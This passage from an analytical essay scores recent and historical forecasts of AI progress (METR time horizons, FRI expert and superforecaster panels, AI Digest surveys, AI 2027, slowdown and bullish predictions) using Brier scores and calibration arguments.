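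Cotra, also at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. After February's results, she thought this was too low and raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The reported work week is between her two guesses, so she may have raised it too far.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and domain experts. When FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Several of these were about AI, including four on benchmarks: language models' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

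| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier formula is the wrong way to score these figures, because the thresholds are the results that AI actually achieved. If each figure is the forecast chance of AI doing at least that well, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50%. On four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25.

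The four questions were not independent, though, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. If we count them as a single outcome, the superforecasters gave a one-in-ten chance to something that happened, which is only weak evidence that they forecast badly.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so these results support the simple baselines less than they seem to. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters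 and $3.50 from experts.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar split in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated other indicators, such as compute.

Forecasts in the survey about 2025 did much better on benchmarks. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column below gives the skill of their median forecast against a baseline of no change.

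| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
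| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The benchmark forecasts deserve less credit than the last column suggests, because a baseline of no change is easy to beat in a fast-moving field. Respondents based their revenue forecast on an outdated figure, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

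The respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time.

Epoch AI found that respondents with short timelines to human-level AI scored about as well as those with longer ones. FRI found no correlation between accuracy on its 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Accuracy on one-year forecasts is therefore little help in choosing between long-range views.

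The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

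If the 80% horizon had doubled every 207 days from the start of the survey, it would have reached 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. Doubling every four months would have brought it to 6.4 hours. The panel's forecast was close to an extension of METR's older trend, even though growth had apparently sped up two years earlier. Part of the gap could be measurement error, since METR found that fitting other reasonable curves raises 80% horizons by up to 100%.

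### A survey of researchers and Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares many recent forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. He suggests that readers who stretched the executives' forecasts of six months to between six and 18 months would have done well.

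His starkest example is a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts. More than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm it.

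If the solution holds, it came 28 years before the researchers' median forecast of 2054. That gap is not a score, because a median of 2054 still means a 50% chance of an earlier date. Scoring the survey would require the probability that researchers gave to a solution within the first two years. Todd did state a probability, 7% by the end of 2027, which would score 0.86.

He acknowledges his other misses. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many of the benchmark's problems between those two results. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

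Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as inside his intervals and two as much too slow. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. Five forecasts are too few to tell much about anyone's calibration, and some of the three counted as inside the intervals had not yet reached their deadline.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two trends. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a logistic curve, the same improvement that takes one model from 2% to 4% takes another from 10% to about 18%, so a low score can rise much faster than its early gains suggest.

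His comparison mostly uses benchmarks and revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined yearly revenue rate of $100 billion by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and progress becomes explosive during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

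A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance of all being right would be 12%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore grades how fast reality moved relative to the scenario. It gives each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept pace and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

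The overall result was about 0.65. The group averaged by category so that compute, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Averaging all 15 equally gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. Averaging by category is defensible, but the group chose it while grading its own work.

The individual results vary widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%.
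- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- The leading American company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals, instead of three to nine.

The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score for the speed-up of AI research was low because the group had mainly changed its estimate of the starting level, not of the growth since then.

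The grading at the end of 2025 also came before the steepest part of the forecast curve. The central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so reaching 120 hours would take more than five doublings in under eight months. The multiplier of 1.04 will probably fall well below 1 when that forecast is graded.

Naam, who is harsher, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario's figure for the length of real research tasks that AI can complete is more than 100 times too high. But the forecast used METR's scale and, as he acknowledges, came with a warning that real work could differ greatly from it. His comparison is good evidence that the forecast is a poor guide to work inside AI companies, but weaker evidence that it was wrong when measured on METR's scale.

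The group has also revised its own forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new data. The group's timelines had shortened slightly by *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising a forecast is sensible, but the original still has to be scored as it was first made.

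### Slowdown forecasts under the same rules

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title has no date, measure or probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. Marcus says in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning larger models and more data without other methods. He credits much of the recent progress to added tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code.

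If the 2022 forecast meant that AI progress was about to stop, it was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and time horizons have since grown from minutes to many hours. The narrower claim about scaling alone has some support from GPT-4.5, which trailed the reasoning model o1 despite its size, though it was still clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models without reasoning. Testing that claim would require measuring models without tools or reasoning, and nobody had agreed on such a test in 2022.

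Some of Marcus's forecasts are much closer to being scorable. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his claim that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a published list by the end of 2025. The claim could be scored if it also had a probability and someone to judge the outcome.

The plateau claims made in November 2024 and in 2025 were mostly headlines and impressions, so they can be scored only by choosing a threshold afterwards. If a slowdown means that the frontier gains fewer than 12 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the claims of both November 2024 and May 2025 failed, because the frontier gained about 14 points in the year after each. A reader who had put 80% on a slowdown would have scored 0.64 both times. The logistic curve fitted to METR's data in February 2026 was more precise than any of these claims, which is why later measurements could refute it so clearly.

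The median forecasts of FRI's experts imply a slowdown, perhaps unintentionally. They put the 80% horizon at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and at eight hours in 2030. That is about 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take roughly two and a half years or more, compared with seven months on METR's older trend. The two medians come from separate questions, so no single expert need have held both views. If horizons kept doubling every 207 days after Claude Mythos Preview, they would reach eight hours by about February 2027.

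Several slowdown forecasts are not yet due:

| Forecast | When it is due | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord: "appreciable slowing in 2027+" | No final date | A measure, a threshold and a probability |
| *METR Time Horizons*: horizons will "likely return to a slower pace" | End of 2027 | A threshold and a number for "likely" |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027*: AI "still not meaningfully self-improving" | End of 2027 | A test for "meaningfully" |

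Ord's forecast has no final date, so no result could prove it wrong, though it could still come true. It could be scored if he gave, for example, a 70% chance that the ECI frontier will gain fewer than 12 points in 2027.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The forecast started from tenfold growth per year, and METR still reported that pace in November, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The forecast has another year to come true.

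*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is an explicit reply to AI 2027, and its author deserves credit for publishing it. But METR has already concluded that AI assistance caused most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, with people still directing the research, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether that is meaningful self-improvement.

### Bullish forecasts under the same rules

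Optimists have made equally vague forecasts. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the prediction as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge, since a model can beat every mathematician at some problems and fail at simple chores.

The same collection includes failed forecasts that were more precise. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. If OpenAI's announced solution is correct, he was about nine months too early, but his score would still be much better than that of Todd, who gave a 7% chance for the end of 2027. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that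 proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does. His forecast was wrong, though the definition was narrow and easy to check.

Some optimistic scenarios circulated that no one fully endorsed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not dramatically so. He gave no probability for the eight-hour scenario, so it can't be scored either, but it shows that the errors of 2025 were not all in the same direction.

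### Longer records

Technology forecasts that look several decades ahead have done worse. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and judged that fewer than half of the forecasts were correct and on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications were. He attributed this success to long, steady improvement in the underlying components.

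If "very likely" means 90%, a hit rate of 50% gives a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. A hit rate of 80% gives 0.17. The computing forecasts were therefore useful, though overconfident. Two other people checking such a list later might score it differently, because many items leave room for interpretation.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past forecasts collected from published documents. It found that quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The first finding agrees with the hindcasts on the costs of energy and other technologies, where simple models did at least as well as experts.

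Long-range forecasts of human-level AI can't yet be fully scored, but some of the predicted dates have passed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s. All three compared the growth of computing power with the estimated computing power of the brain. The AI Futures Project thinks their forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what their contemporaries would have said. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and nobody can yet say whether Kurzweil and Legg were right.

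### Why the recent record is weaker than it looks

Forecasters have answered many questions over the past few years, but far fewer of the outcomes were independent. Scores on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and computer use all rose partly because developers learned to train reasoning models. A forecaster's results on nearly every question would therefore have depended on whether they expected that one development. A fair test would need several periods with different outcomes, including at least one real slowdown.

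Forecasts that were too low can also be identified sooner than forecasts that were too high. If someone predicts a horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, a result of four hours in June proves the forecast too low, but a forecast of 20 hours can't be proved too high until the year ends. Todd's scorecard, written in October, includes several forecasts for the end of 2026, so it would show more underestimates than overestimates even if the forecasters were unbiased. But many of the misses are large enough that timing is unlikely to explain all of them.

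People also tend to grade famous forecasts, which are often famous because they came true. If 50 people each guess at random on five even-odds questions, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them will get all five right and look like an expert. Tournaments avoid this by fixing the questions and the participants beforehand.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misquote. The median expert on FRI's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. The often-cited median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%, and the overall median date is in the late 2050s. The question can also resolve only if the panel exists and votes.

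Some documents list possible futures without saying how likely each is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown or plateau, growth at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. This list is useful for governments that want to prepare for each case, but no result in 2030 could count against it. If the report had given probabilities, such as 20% for a slowdown or plateau, 60% for continued growth and 20% for acceleration, and defined the thresholds between them, readers could score it alongside the other forecasts.
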